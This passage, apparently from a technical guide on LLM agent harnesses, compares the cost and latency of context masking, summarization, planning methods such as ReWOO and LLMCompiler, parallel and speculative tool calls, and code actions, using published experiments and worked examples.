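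The researchers also combined the two methods by masking from the eleventh turn and summarizing only after 53 turns. On 50 bugs, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. When they kept the original N of 21, the combination cost more, because the two methods kept breaking the cache. The best window also depended on the harness. In OpenHands, M = 10 made the agent much worse, and masking matched summarization only after they retuned the window. They suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history while SWE-agent deletes them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

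The savings depend on the price of cached tokens. For Gemini, Lindenbauer and colleagues report the bill from Google's cloud service. They ran the Qwen models on their own machines and applied Alibaba's list prices to the recorded tokens. Alibaba had no separate cached price for Qwen3-32B, so they counted every reread token at the full price, which they acknowledge inflated the cost. The saving they report for Qwen3-32B therefore doesn't apply to a provider that discounts cached tokens.

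### When a removal pays for itself

Yang and colleagues, whose cost formula the previous section used, derived a rule for when a removal saves money. Suppose that the harness deletes B tokens just before a request, and that R requests remain, counting that one. Without the deletion, those B tokens would have come from the cache, so each remaining request becomes cheaper by c·B. Let S be the number of cached tokens that come after the deleted text. They no longer match the cache, so for one request they cost the full price instead of the cached one, which adds (1 − c)·S. Removal pays when

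```
R · c · B  >  (1 - c) · S
```

Without a cache discount (c = 1), the right side is zero, so any removal saves money. As c falls, the saving on the left shrinks and the penalty on the right grows.

In the forty-turn example, each turn adds 300 tokens of thought and action and an observation of 1,700 tokens. With rolling masking and M = 10, the harness masks one observation before every request from the twelfth on. Ten turns follow that observation, but the provider hasn't cached the newest one yet, so S is nine turns, or 18,000 tokens. At c = 0.1:

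```
R × 0.1 × 1,700  >  0.9 × 18,000        R > 95
```

Masking this one observation recovers its cost only after about 95 further requests, but the run has at most 29 left. The next request masks another observation and incurs the penalty again.

The harness could instead wait until the context holds thirty observations, then mask the oldest twenty at once. B is then 34,000 tokens. S is the same 18,000 tokens plus the 19 thoughts and actions between the masked observations, for a total of 23,700.

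```
R × 0.1 × 34,000  >  0.9 × 23,700       R > 6.3
```

The batch recovers its cost after seven requests, and ten remain. The table gives the cost of the whole run in units of one uncached input token, excluding the length of the placeholders and any surcharge for cache writes.

| Cached price (c) | No masking | One observation masked per turn | Twenty masked before request 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
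| 1 (no discount) | 2,020,000 | 1,280,500 (−37%) | 1,680,000 (−17%) |
| 0.1 | 335,200 | 731,050 (+118%) | 322,530 (−4%) |
| 0.025 | 194,800 | 685,300 (+252%) | 209,400 (+7%) |

Rolling masking is the cheapest choice without a discount, but it more than doubles the cost with one. It breaks even at c = 0.41, far above current prices. Batching can save money, but not much. At c = 0.1, the best single batch for this run masks 14 observations before request 25 and saves 5.5%.

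At c = 0.025, the price for Claude Fable 5.2, the batch of twenty takes 28 further requests to pay for itself. Anthropic's surcharge for cache writes raises that to 35. As cached input gets cheaper, a run has to be longer before removal saves money.

### Masking with cheap cached input

Yang and colleagues tested the rule in more than 20,000 runs of open models, most of them on real software bugs. Their main comparison used 201 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, none of which had been used to design the methods. The harness was mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a command line.

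Besides rolling masking and summaries, they tested batched masking, which masks the oldest ten observations whenever twenty have accumulated. They also turned the inequality into a policy, break-even masking, which masks all but the latest ten observations as soon as the inequality predicts a saving. The harness can measure B and S but must estimate R from the length of earlier runs. The last method, modelled on a system called AgentDiet, uses extra model calls to trim redundant or outdated text from tool results. Each cell gives the change in cost compared with an unmanaged context, first at c = 0.1 and then without a cache discount.

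| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116%, −19% | +87%, −25% | +76%, −24% |
| Batched masking | +5%, −22% | +12%, −4% | −14%, −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3%, −26% | +2%, −21% | +7%, −21% |
| Summarization | +22%, −14% | +28%, +3% | −19%, −53% |
| Trimming by a model | +36%, +4% | +31%, +7% | +29%, +2% |

The 116% increase is close to the 118% that the rule gives for the forty-turn example. Rolling masking became cheaper than no masking only when cached input cost between 0.38 and 0.55 of the normal price. For two of the three models, leaving the context alone was cheapest at c = 0.1. Summarization was cheapest for Qwen3.8-27B, but it lowered the share of bugs solved by 7.8 points. Break-even masking left the solve rate about the same over the two models it was tested on.

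Yang and colleagues compared 33 combinations of method, model and harness in total. None was cheaper than an unmanaged context at every price in the current range, which they put at c from 0.025 to 0.1.

These results appear to contradict the halved bills in *The Complexity Trap*. The harness doesn't explain the difference, because rolling masking in SWE-agent also doubled the cost at c = 0.1 and cut it by 29% without a discount. Run length may explain part of it, because even rolling masking can recover its cost in a very long run. A few such runs seem to have raised the average cost of an unmanaged Qwen3-Coder run in *The Complexity Trap*, since that average had a margin of error of 26 cents, compared with 6 cents with masking. For Gemini, Google's automatic caching may also have missed some of the repeated text.

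The comparison in *Context Has a Price* also has limits. It used only open models, with thinking switched off where possible, and its costs were calculated by applying prices to recorded tokens, not taken from a provider's bill. Commercial models that reason at length may react differently to missing text.

### Missing information and longer runs

The break-even rule assumes that the agent would take the same actions after a removal. To test this, Yang and colleagues recalculated the cost of finished runs without masking as if the harness had masked old observations, leaving every action unchanged. In SWE-agent at c = 0.1, batched and break-even masking would have saved 14 to 22%. In real runs with masking, batched masking cost 24% more than no masking, and break-even masking cost 9.6% more.

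The agent had taken more turns, with the average run growing from 92 to 116 steps under break-even masking. Some of the extra steps repeated commands whose output the harness had masked. Rolling masking caused 5.7 such repeats per run in SWE-agent and 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent. Each repeat takes a full turn and adds the same text to the context again at full price.

A harness can't easily avoid this by masking only useless text. Yang and colleagues found that only 12% of observation tokens were provably out of date, for instance because the agent had since edited the file. Masking only those would have saved 4.6% without a cache discount.

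More informative placeholders reduce the problem. In one experiment, the harness replaced each old observation with a short digest of the function definitions, search hits, file paths and test results in it. A program extracted these by fixed rules, without a model call. On 78 bugs, digests cost 17.7% less than batched masking with plain placeholders, but 2.4% more than no masking. The agent could recall any original output with a command, but never did in 156 runs.

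Wisznia and colleagues divide the cost of any change to the history into a mechanical and a behavioral part. The mechanical part is what the change would cost if the agent still wrote the same tokens. The behavioral part is the cost of what the agent does differently. The change saves money if the two parts add up to less than zero.

The extra work can help an agent solve more tasks. Wisznia and colleagues had Qwen3-8B work through chains of tasks from ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. With earlier reasoning kept, carrying the history from task to task cost 40% less than starting each task with an empty context, but the agent did less work on each task and solved 17 of 96 new tasks instead of 30.

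### Long runs and other agents

The rule predicts that removing old observations should save money in long runs, where R is large, and several experiments support this. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps per bug in mini-SWE-agent. At c = 0.1, break-even masking cut its cost by 12.7% and raised the share of bugs solved by 7.8 percentage points, largely because fewer runs hit the context limit. At c = 0.025, the same policy cost more than not masking.

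*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to Pi, an open-source coding harness, on 51 tasks from EdgeBench. A task used about 42 million tokens on average with GPT-5.6 Sol. One change allows compaction only when the agent finishes a step of its plan and the expected saving exceeds the cost of rewriting the cache, unless the context window is nearly full. At the providers' prices, this change cut the total cost from $1,339 to $935 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from $1,741 to $1,537 with Claude Opus 5. The average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 44.8 to 49.2 with Opus 5.

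Two other systems that aim to protect the cache also report large savings. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that three runs of Kimi K2.6 with its compaction method cost 1.9 times as much as a single run without it, which makes each run about 37% cheaper. *TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that waits until a block of text is no longer relevant and then removes text in batches. It reports savings of 56 to 61% on isolated tasks and 61 to 87% in continuous sessions. Both results come from the methods' designers, on different benchmarks from the one Yang and colleagues used.

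Satish and colleagues compared 65 ways of compressing the history in nearly 35,000 runs with three open models. On SWE-bench with a Qwen3.5 model, clearing old tool results only when the context passed a threshold cut the estimated cost to 71% of that of an unmanaged context. Clearing them after every step cut it only to 95%. The two methods solved about the same share of bugs, 53.7% and 51.3% respectively. Summarizing the history used about as many tokens as clearing at a threshold, but its solve rate was 11 percentage points lower than with an unmanaged context.

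On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, eleven of the twelve compression methods lowered the same model's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Every method also made the runs slower, with most taking 1.05 to 1.8 times as long, even though they used only a quarter to two fifths of the tokens.

The effect also differs between harnesses that use the same model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran four agents on ten tasks each, with and without AgentDiet. The agents looked for vulnerabilities in open-source software by constructing inputs that crash a program. The costs include the cost of the extra model that trims the history.

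| Agent | Model | Cost without and with AgentDiet | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43, $15.94 | 8, 8 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58, $11.26 | 10, 10 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $49.34, $28.10 | 5, 4 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $21.06, $25.24 | 5, 4 |

AgentDiet lowered the cost for two agents and raised it for the other two. Part of the saving for Codex came from tasks that it failed. On the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without AgentDiet, AgentDiet raised the cost by 10%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each task was run only once. In two OpenCode runs, Lu and colleagues documented that the agent had to retrieve information again after the compression had removed it.

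The provider's caching rules can also reverse the result. On a server that reuses everything it has computed, Wisznia and colleagues had found that dropping earlier reasoning cost more than keeping it. When they recalculated the same Qwen3-8B runs for a server that reuses nothing, dropping it cost 0.34 times as much as keeping it. They also simulated a window that keeps only the latest five blocks of reasoning, which shortened the prompts by 1.6% but made the runs about four times as expensive, because every move of the window broke the cache. Deleting each block immediately stayed within 2% of the cost of keeping them all, because almost no text came after the deletion.

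### Shortening observations early

S counts the text after a deletion, so removing an observation soon after it arrives invalidates very little of the cache. If the harness in the forty-turn example replaces an observation after the model has read it twice, S is a single turn of 2,000 tokens. Removing a 1,700-token observation then pays off after 11 requests instead of 95, and removing a 10,000-token observation pays off after two.

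One mechanism in *SoL-Pi* saves any tool result over 10 kilobytes to disk and sends it in full for two requests. After that, it sends only an excerpt of about one kilobyte and a reference the agent can use to fetch the original. With Claude Opus 5, this cut the total cost on EdgeBench by 32%, from $1,741 to $1,176, and the average score rose from 44.8 to 47.0. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the saving was only 5%.

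A harness can also shorten a long result before the model sees it, which leaves the cache intact. Yang and colleagues cut every command output over 2,000 characters to its first 1,400 and last 400. The runs grew from 52 to 60 commands and cost 3.6% more at c = 0.1. In another test, they replaced exact repetitions of earlier text with a reference to the first copy. This should have saved about 4.5% if the agent had taken the same actions, but it took more steps and the runs cost 4.0% more.

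*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured actual bills for Claude Code. The strongest compression setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results but raised the cost by 6.8%. Across tasks, the correlation between the reduction in tool output and the change in cost was only 0.15.

Their runs averaged about 4.5 turns, so observations had little time to accumulate. Instructions and tool definitions accounted for about 75% of the cost and tool results for only 3.3%, so even deleting every tool result would have saved little. In a run of forty turns or more, observations matter much more.

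Weinberger and Hozez also found that compressed output can break commands that depend on it. Agents often pass the output of one command to another, for example to count the lines that contain a word. The compression tool had replaced the raw search results with a ranked summary, so the second command counted the lines of the summary and returned a wrong number without an error message. In other cases, the tool altered lines of code that the agent had to quote exactly to edit a file. Weinberger and Hozez fixed both problems, the first by switching off ranking whenever another program reads the output. Letting the agent filter data in code avoids the conflict, because the program reads the full result and only its final output enters the context.

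### Notes and state outside the context

Another option is to store the history in a file or database and give the model only a short summary of its progress. Jabbarvaziri (2026), in *Remember, Don't Re-read*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on two small tasks, tuning a machine learning model's settings over 15 rounds and speeding up a slow Python function over 40 rounds. The usual version put the full history of attempts into each prompt. The version with stored history included only the best result so far, the last few attempts, short notes on strategy and a limited number of recent messages.

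Outside state used 90% fewer tokens in the tuning task and 52% fewer in the coding task, with similar final results. Jabbarvaziri estimated the token counts and did not account for caching. A complete history only grows at the end, so almost all of it can come from the cache, while a sliding window of recent messages changes near its beginning at every round. At c = 0.1, if caching had worked fully for the complete history and not at all for the window, the coding task would have cost about twice as much with outside state as with the complete history.

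A much smaller state block can avoid that trade-off. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the task, the previous step, the current observation and a few lines on its progress. In ALFWorld, the household game, those lines record the target object, whether the agent is holding it, the object's destination and which places the agent has checked. An ordinary program updates them by fixed rules. The researchers also trained a small add-on to the model for each type of task, so the prompt didn't need instructions or examples.

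With Qwen3-8B, the agent used about 3,000 tokens per ALFWorld game, compared with 34,000 with ReAct, and succeeded in 89.6% of unseen games. The method suits tasks that recur in nearly the same form, because somebody has to write the tracking rules and collect successful runs for each type of task. Listing the relevant facts in advance seems harder for an unfamiliar software bug.

Lu and colleagues built AVRI, a vulnerability research tool that leaves the agent's context alone and adds a stored record of the agent's findings about the code and where the evidence for each is. In one example, a program copies data into an eight-byte buffer, and a check in another function requires the input to be at least two bytes longer than the data. After compaction, the agent can look up that check in the record and work out that overflowing the buffer with nine bytes of data takes an eleven-byte input,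 without rereading the function. On 20 tasks, AVRI lowered the total cost by 18.0% for Codex and by 23.7% for OpenCode, with no loss in success.

### Helper agents

A main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns only its result. The files and search results the subagent reads never enter the main agent's context, and the main agent's cache stays intact.

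In the forty-turn example, suppose a helper with the same instructions does fifteen turns of searching, and the main agent spends one turn on the request and its result. At c = 0.1, the helper's run costs 92,700 units and the main agent's 26 turns cost 184,000, for a total 17% below the 335,200 units for one agent working alone. The saving comes from splitting one long history into two shorter ones, and it assumes the helper's fifteen turns replace fifteen of the main agent's.

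In a test by Yang and colleagues, having a smaller model explore the code first did not clearly lower the total cost. Qwen3.5-9B ran up to 15 commands and gave Qwen3.6-27B a short list of places to edit, with the code from those places. The larger model then ran about six fewer search and read commands, and its cost fell by 20%. With the smaller model's tokens priced at a third of the larger model's, the total cost fell by 8%, which was within the noise. With both models at the same price, the total rose by 15%. The smaller model pointed to a function that needed editing in only 57% of runs. When it missed, the larger model was less likely to edit the right function than without help.

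*SoL-Pi* uses the helper model more narrowly. When a build or test prints a log of four kilobytes or more, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, extracts the key lines. An ordinary program then checks that every quotation matches the original log exactly, and the harness uses the full log if any quotation doesn't. This lowered the cost on EdgeBench by 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16% with Opus 5. The average score barely changed with GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 44.8 to 43.4 with Opus 5.

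## Can the model plan its tool calls before it sees any results?

The model can plan its tool calls in advance when it is clear from the task which calls it needs, such as when comparing two named companies. The model writes the whole plan in one request, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the results once at the end. This saves tokens and waiting time. In exploratory work such as debugging, the next call usually depends on what the last one returned, so a plan made in advance soon goes wrong.

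### Time spent waiting

In the basic loop, the model and its tools take turns. The model can't choose its next call until the last result arrives, and a tool can't start until the model has finished writing the call. Suppose a question needs two unrelated searches, each reply takes the model three seconds, and each search takes two. One search at a time takes 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 13 seconds. If the model requests both searches in its first reply, the total is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 seconds, because the searches overlap and the model writes one reply fewer. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, express this as

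```
time = sum over turns of (model time + time of the slowest tool call in that turn)
```

The share of time that agents spend on tools depends on the work. In the benchmarks of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71 to 98% of the running time, which leaves at most 29% for tools. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), whose agents worked against a time limit, tools took 54 to 73%. If tools take a share f of the time, running them entirely while the model is working makes a run at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.4 times at 29% and 3.7 times at 73%.

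A few slow calls cause most of the wait. *TraceLab* (2026) found that calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of Claude's calls in coding sessions but 92% of its tool time. Calls under a second made up 70% of calls but less than 1% of the time. Running ten file reads at once therefore saves little time compared with overlapping one long test run with other work.

### ReWOO: one plan with placeholders

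Xu and colleagues released ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", in May 2023. A language model acting as the planner writes all the steps at once and gives each future result a name, such as #E1. Tools, called workers, execute the steps, and software replaces each name with the actual result. In another request, a model acting as the solver reads the task, the plan and all the results, then writes the answer.

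For the question about the last train home after Friday's concert, the run might look like this:

```
PLANNER WRITES
  Plan: Look up Friday's concert.
  #E1 = Diary[2026-12-11]
  Plan: Pick out the town and the finishing time.
  #E2 = LLM[In which town is this concert, and when does it end? #E1]
  Plan: Find later trains home.
  #E3 = Trains[To Ilkley on 2026-12-11, from this place after this time: #E2]

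WORKERS FILL IN
  #E1 = 19:30-22:15 Concert, Leeds Town Hall
  #E2 = Leeds, 22:15
  #E3 = 22:32, 23:18

SOLVER ANSWERS
  The last train leaves Leeds at 23:18.
```

The second and third steps each depend on the one before, and the planner wrote both without knowing the town. The second step is a small request to a language model, needed because the software can only paste text and the diary entry contains more than the train search needs.

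Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same tools for both. GPT-4 judged the answers. Each cell gives the average tokens per question and the accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Solved examples in the prompt | ReAct | ReWOO | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6 | 9,795, 40.8 | 1,986, 42.4 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 4,213, 59.4 | 1,341, 66.6 | 68% |
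| GSM8K (school math) | 1 | 1,874, 62.0 | 1,089, 62.4 | 42% |
| StrategyQA | 1 | 1,686, 64.6 | 1,287, 66.6 | 24% |
| PhysicsQA | 1 | 2,163, 64.1 | 1,226, 66.0 | 43% |
| SportsUnderstanding | 1 | 1,720, 58.6 | 854, 61.3 | 50% |

Xu and colleagues report an average token saving of 64%. This figure compares average token counts, so HotpotQA dominates it; averaging the six benchmarks' percentage savings gives 51%. The accuracy differences are mostly small. On HotpotQA, ReWOO's lead of 1.6 points is within the noise, and ReAct was ahead by 1.8 points when only exact matches counted. ReWOO's largest lead is on TriviaQA, but the same model scored 80.6% there without tools.

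Much of the saving on HotpotQA came from the solved examples. The ReAct agent reread all six at each of its five or so steps per question, while ReWOO's planner read them once. ReAct's examples were also longer because they included observations from Wikipedia. The paper doesn't give exact token counts for each part, but using the growth formula, I estimate that rereading the fixed beginning of the prompt accounts for roughly 70 to 85% of the gap if each step added 150 to 300 tokens. With prompt caching, that part of the saving would be much smaller today.

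Separating the planner from the tools also lets a small model do the planning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 plans that had led to correct answers. As the planner, it matched the much larger GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA.

### LLMCompiler: running independent calls together

ReWOO reduces the number of model requests but still executes its steps one after another. LLMCompiler, released in December 2023, also reduces requests, and it can run steps at the same time. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon et al., 2024) takes this idea from compilers, which look for instructions that a processor can execute simultaneously.

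The planner writes a list of tasks in which a placeholder such as $1 stands for the result of task 1. The placeholders define a dependency graph, linking each task to the tasks that need its result. For example, to find how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's, the planner writes two searches, $1 and $2, and a calculation that uses both. A scheduler, which is ordinary code, starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready, so both searches start immediately and the calculation waits for the slower one. The scheduler can also start the first task while the planner is still writing the third, which made runs up to 1.3 times as fast.

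If the task needs more work, the system sends the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Which partial solutions look promising depends on earlier results, so the system plans one round at a time. With GPT-4, this took 84 seconds per game, while an existing method that explored the candidates in sequence took 241 seconds and had about the same success rate.

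The next table compares LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel calls, which were new at the time. The HotpotQA questions are only those that compare two things. Each Movie Recommendation question needs eight searches. ParallelQA, which Kim and colleagues wrote, mixes searches with calculations that depend on them. Each cell gives accuracy, seconds per question and dollars per thousand questions.

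| Benchmark | ReAct | OpenAI parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.5%, 7.1 s, $5.00 | 62.1%, 4.4 s, $2.66 | 62.0%, 4.0 s, $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | 72.5%, 20.5 s, $20.46 | 77.0%, 7.4 s, $6.14 | 77.1%, 5.5 s, $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | 89.1%, 35.9 s, $480 | 87.3%, 19.3 s, $260 | 89.4%, 16.7 s, $103 |

LLMCompiler was 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as native parallel calls. Most of the speedup over ReAct therefore came from running calls in parallel, which models can now do without a separate planner. The difference in cost between LLMCompiler and native parallel calls was larger than the difference in speed. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower cost to the planner's short examples, which contain no observations, and on ParallelQA also to planning everything in one request where native calls could need three. The prices included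 no discount for cached input.

ReAct also repeated calls it had already made and answered before it had all the information. Extra instructions against both mistakes raised its Movie Recommendation score from 68.6% to the 72.5% in the table. A plan prevents these mistakes because the scheduler runs all eight searches, whatever the first few return.

In WebShop, the simulated online shop, Kim and colleagues had LLMCompiler open all ten search results at once before choosing a product. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler bought the right product in 55.6% of tasks, against 35.2% for ReAct, which tended to settle on a product too soon. LLMCompiler took 27 seconds against ReAct's 20, mainly because of the planner.

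### Parallel calls in current models

Current models can request several calls in one reply, and Claude does so by default. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the harness run them together or in order, but requires it to return all the results in one message. Sending them in separate messages leads the model to stop making parallel calls. If one call fails and the harness skips the later ones, it must still return an error for each skipped call. OpenAI lets developers turn parallel calls off and doesn't allow its built-in tools in a parallel batch.

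Web research benefits a lot from parallel calls. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 before each turn how many calls to make. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, an agent making one call per turn reached 66% accuracy, took 1,523 seconds per question and cost $102.50 in total. With three calls per turn, it reached 68%, took 904 seconds and cost $65.70.

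The extra calls also exposed errors. In one case, a tool failed to read a file on tuition fees at Virginia Tech, and the model that summarizes pages for the tool made up an answer. The agent that made one call per turn accepted it. The agent that made parallel calls had requested the same information several times, saw that the answers disagreed and searched again. But more calls did not always help. With a limit of 100 turns, accuracy was 60% with five calls per turn and 63% with eight.

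Coding agents can run far fewer calls in parallel. Yu and colleagues analyzed 212 long runs by Claude and Codex, which averaged 242 turns and 9,315 seconds of tool time. Fewer than 10% of the turns contained more than one call, and parallel execution saved just 54 seconds per run. An agent usually needs the result of a test run to decide what to do next, so the model can't put the next call in the same reply.

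### Starting calls before the model asks

Newer systems try to recover that time without asking the model for a plan. One way is to let the model keep working while a tool runs, which is called asynchronous execution. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that returns a placeholder as soon as the model makes a call. The model can pass the placeholder to later calls, much as in ReWOO, or ask to wait for the real value. The harness adds each result to the context when it arrives. By default, tools run in order, and calls may overlap only if developers have marked them as not conflicting. If a call fails, the harness cancels every call that depends on it and reports the cancellations separately from the original failure.

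On 300 software bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol worked 1.40 times as fast with this system as with the ordinary harness and fixed about the same share of them (79.3% compared with 79.0%). Native parallel calls made it only 1.04 times as fast. However, *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents several tasks at once, found that they had trouble keeping track of each task before its results arrived.

The other way is speculative execution. The system guesses the next call and starts it early, while the model is still reasoning or an earlier tool is still running. If the model then asks for exactly that call, the result is ready or on its way. If not, the system discards it. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, give the condition for saving time as

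```
share of turns guessed correctly × time saved per correct guess  ≥  overhead per turn
```

One system predicts a model's next tool call by forcing a copy of the model to write the call immediately, without finishing its reasoning. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and other tools, the copy of Qwen3-32B named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got the exact arguments right only 7.6% of the time. When the copy wrote the call after 80% of the reasoning, the arguments were right 61.0% of the time. The model seems to settle on searching from the start and use its reasoning to decide what to search for. Predicting later is more accurate but saves less time.

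Predicting several calls ahead is harder still. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Predictions matched the next call 20.9% of the time, the next three calls in a row 2.4% of the time, and the next five 1.2% of the time. This is the most direct evidence on how far ahead an agent's calls can be predicted, but the test is strict because a plan can succeed with different calls from those the agent would have made.

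The table converts the measured speed-ups into reductions in running time.

| System | What it does early | Test | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Lets the model continue with placeholders | SWE-bench Lite | 29% |
| Bai, Lv and colleagues | Guesses the next call with the same model | GAIA | 10% (median) |
| Yu and colleagues | Runs guessed calls in isolated copies of the files | SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench | 24%; 26% |
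| Chen and colleagues | Guesses both calls and results | Terminal-Bench | 12 to 33% |

Chen and colleagues replayed recorded runs and calculated the model's speed, so their figures come from a simulation. The time saving was largest for the fastest models, which spend a greater share of the run waiting for tools.

Liu and Kundu (2026) went further in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*. In their system, a smaller model guesses the main model's next call and the few steps after it. If the main model makes the guessed call, the system accepts the other steps too. This saved 18.6% of the time on simulated telecom support and 44.9% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The system completed slightly fewer AppWorld tasks, plausibly because the weaker model chose some of the actions.

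Speculation uses extra computing and can't save tokens in the main model's context. In the system of Yu and colleagues, the main model read and wrote about as many tokens as it did without speculation, 8.3 million per task, and the predictors added 1.6 million. The predictors used nearly as much GPU time as the main model. The system runs its guesses in copies of the files so that it can undo wrong ones. It never speculates on an email or any other action it can't undo, and it doesn't guess edits, because their content depends on what the agent has read.

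### When a plan fails

A plan made in advance can go wrong when a step depends on something the planner can't predict. Xu and colleagues give an example from the household game ALFWorld, in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room has more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets, and the planner doesn't know which one holds the vase, so it has to plan a visit to every one. A ReAct agent can stop looking when it finds the vase.

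A plan may also rest on a wrong assumption. ReWOO sometimes planned to look up a person on Wikipedia and extract the person's age from the result. When the result didn't contain the age, the remaining steps ran anyway. In the concert example, a diary entry that read only "Concert with Priya" would leave the train search with an empty place name. Xu and colleagues read 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA. Useless search results played a part in 29 of ReWOO's failures and 20 of ReAct's, while faulty reasoning played a part in 51 of ReWOO's and 76 of ReAct's.

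The evidence on tool errors is less clear. When Xu and colleagues made every tool answer "No evidence found.", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct kept switching between two broken tools until it ran out of space, while ReWOO's solver could still answer some questions from memory. But no agent could have recovered by switching tools in this test, because all of them were broken. When only one source fails, a ReAct agent can read the error and try another, which an agent following a fixed plan can't do.

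A system can correct a failed plan by replanning, which requires another model request that reads the results so far. The forty-turn run from the earlier sections, which makes 39 calls and then answers, gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the agent could plan all the calls at once, or ten at a time, with the same calls, results and written text in each case. Costs are in units of one uncached input token and exclude any surcharge for cache writes.

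| Method | Model requests | No caching | Cached input at 0.1 | Cached input at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 40 | 2,020,000 | 335,200 | 194,800 |
| Ten calls per plan | 5 | 308,000 | 164,000 | 152,000 |
| One plan for all calls | 2 | 158,000 | 149,000 | 148,250 |

With caching, replanning after every ten calls costs only 3 to 10% more than making a single plan. Calls wasted by a wrong plan are the larger expense. If half the calls in each plan are useless, the agent has to make 78 calls to get the same 39 results. Compared with making one call at a time, the run then costs just 7% less at a cached price of 0.1, for a total of 312,500, and 50% more at 0.025. Planning ahead used to save enough on rereading to offset many wasted calls, but cheap cached input has removed most of that saving.

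Replanning also takes time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The guide recommends planning for well-defined tasks with known tools, and ReAct where each result determines the next step. The model can also combine the two by planning the main stages and working through each one in an ordinary loop, so an unexpected result in one stage doesn't invalidate the others. If the planner can anticipate a result, such as an empty search, the plan can instead include a branch for it, which is easier to write in a program than in a list of calls.

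## How do code actions work, and what did CodeAct show?

A code action is a short program, usually in Python, that the model writes in place of a JSON tool call. The program can call several tools, pass the result of one to the next, and return only the part the model needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach as CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In their tests, the best model solved about three quarters of a set of multi-step tasks with code and about half with JSON calls. However, the JSON agents could make only one call per turn, a limit that current agents don't have.

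### From program to observation

The model again receives a description of each tool, but as a Python function, for example `click_url(url: str) -> str`. When it replies with a block of code, the harness runs the block in a Python interpreter, where the tools exist as ordinary functions. If the code calls one, the result goes back to the running program, not to the model. The observation is whatever the program prints, or the error message if it fails.

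The interpreter usually stays open for the whole run, as in a Jupyter notebook, so a variable from turn 1 still exists at turn 5. Its contents sit in the computer's memory and use no tokens. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that shows the model only a preview of each input. For a list of a hundred numbers, the preview gives the type, the length, and the first and last five entries. The model can still write a loop over all hundred, because the variable holds the complete list.

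### Five shops, two ways

Suppose a user in Britain wants to know which of five shops has the lowest price for a tent. The agent has two tools. The `price` tool returns a shop's record for a product, including the price in local currency, and `rate` returns the value in pounds of one unit of a currency. With one JSON call per turn, the calls and observations are as follows. The dots stand for the rest of each record, such as delivery terms and reviews.

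```
1  {"name": "price", "arguments": {"shop": "Leeds", "item": "tent"}}
      {"amount": 62.00, "currency": "GBP", ...}
2  {"name": "price", "arguments": {"shop": "Paris", "item": "tent"}}
      {"amount": 69.00, "currency": "EUR", ...}
3  {"name": "price", "arguments": {"shop": "Berlin", "item": "tent"}}
      {"amount": 71.50, "currency": "EUR", ...}
4  {"name": "price", "arguments": {"shop": "Oslo", "item": "tent"}}
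      {"amount": 760.00, "currency": "NOK", ...}
5  {"name": "price", "arguments": {"shop": "New York", "item": "tent"}}
      {"amount": 82.00, "currency": "USD", ...}
6  {"name": "rate", "arguments": {"currency": "EUR"}}
      0.87
7  {"name": "rate", "arguments": {"currency": "NOK"}}
      0.074
8  {"name": "rate", "arguments": {"currency": "USD"}}
      0.75
```

At turn 9 the model does four multiplications, compares the results and answers that Oslo is cheapest at £56.24. With a code action, it writes this at turn 1 and answers at turn 2:

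```
cost = {}
for shop in ["Leeds", "Paris", "Berlin", "Oslo", "New York"]:
    record = price(shop, "tent")
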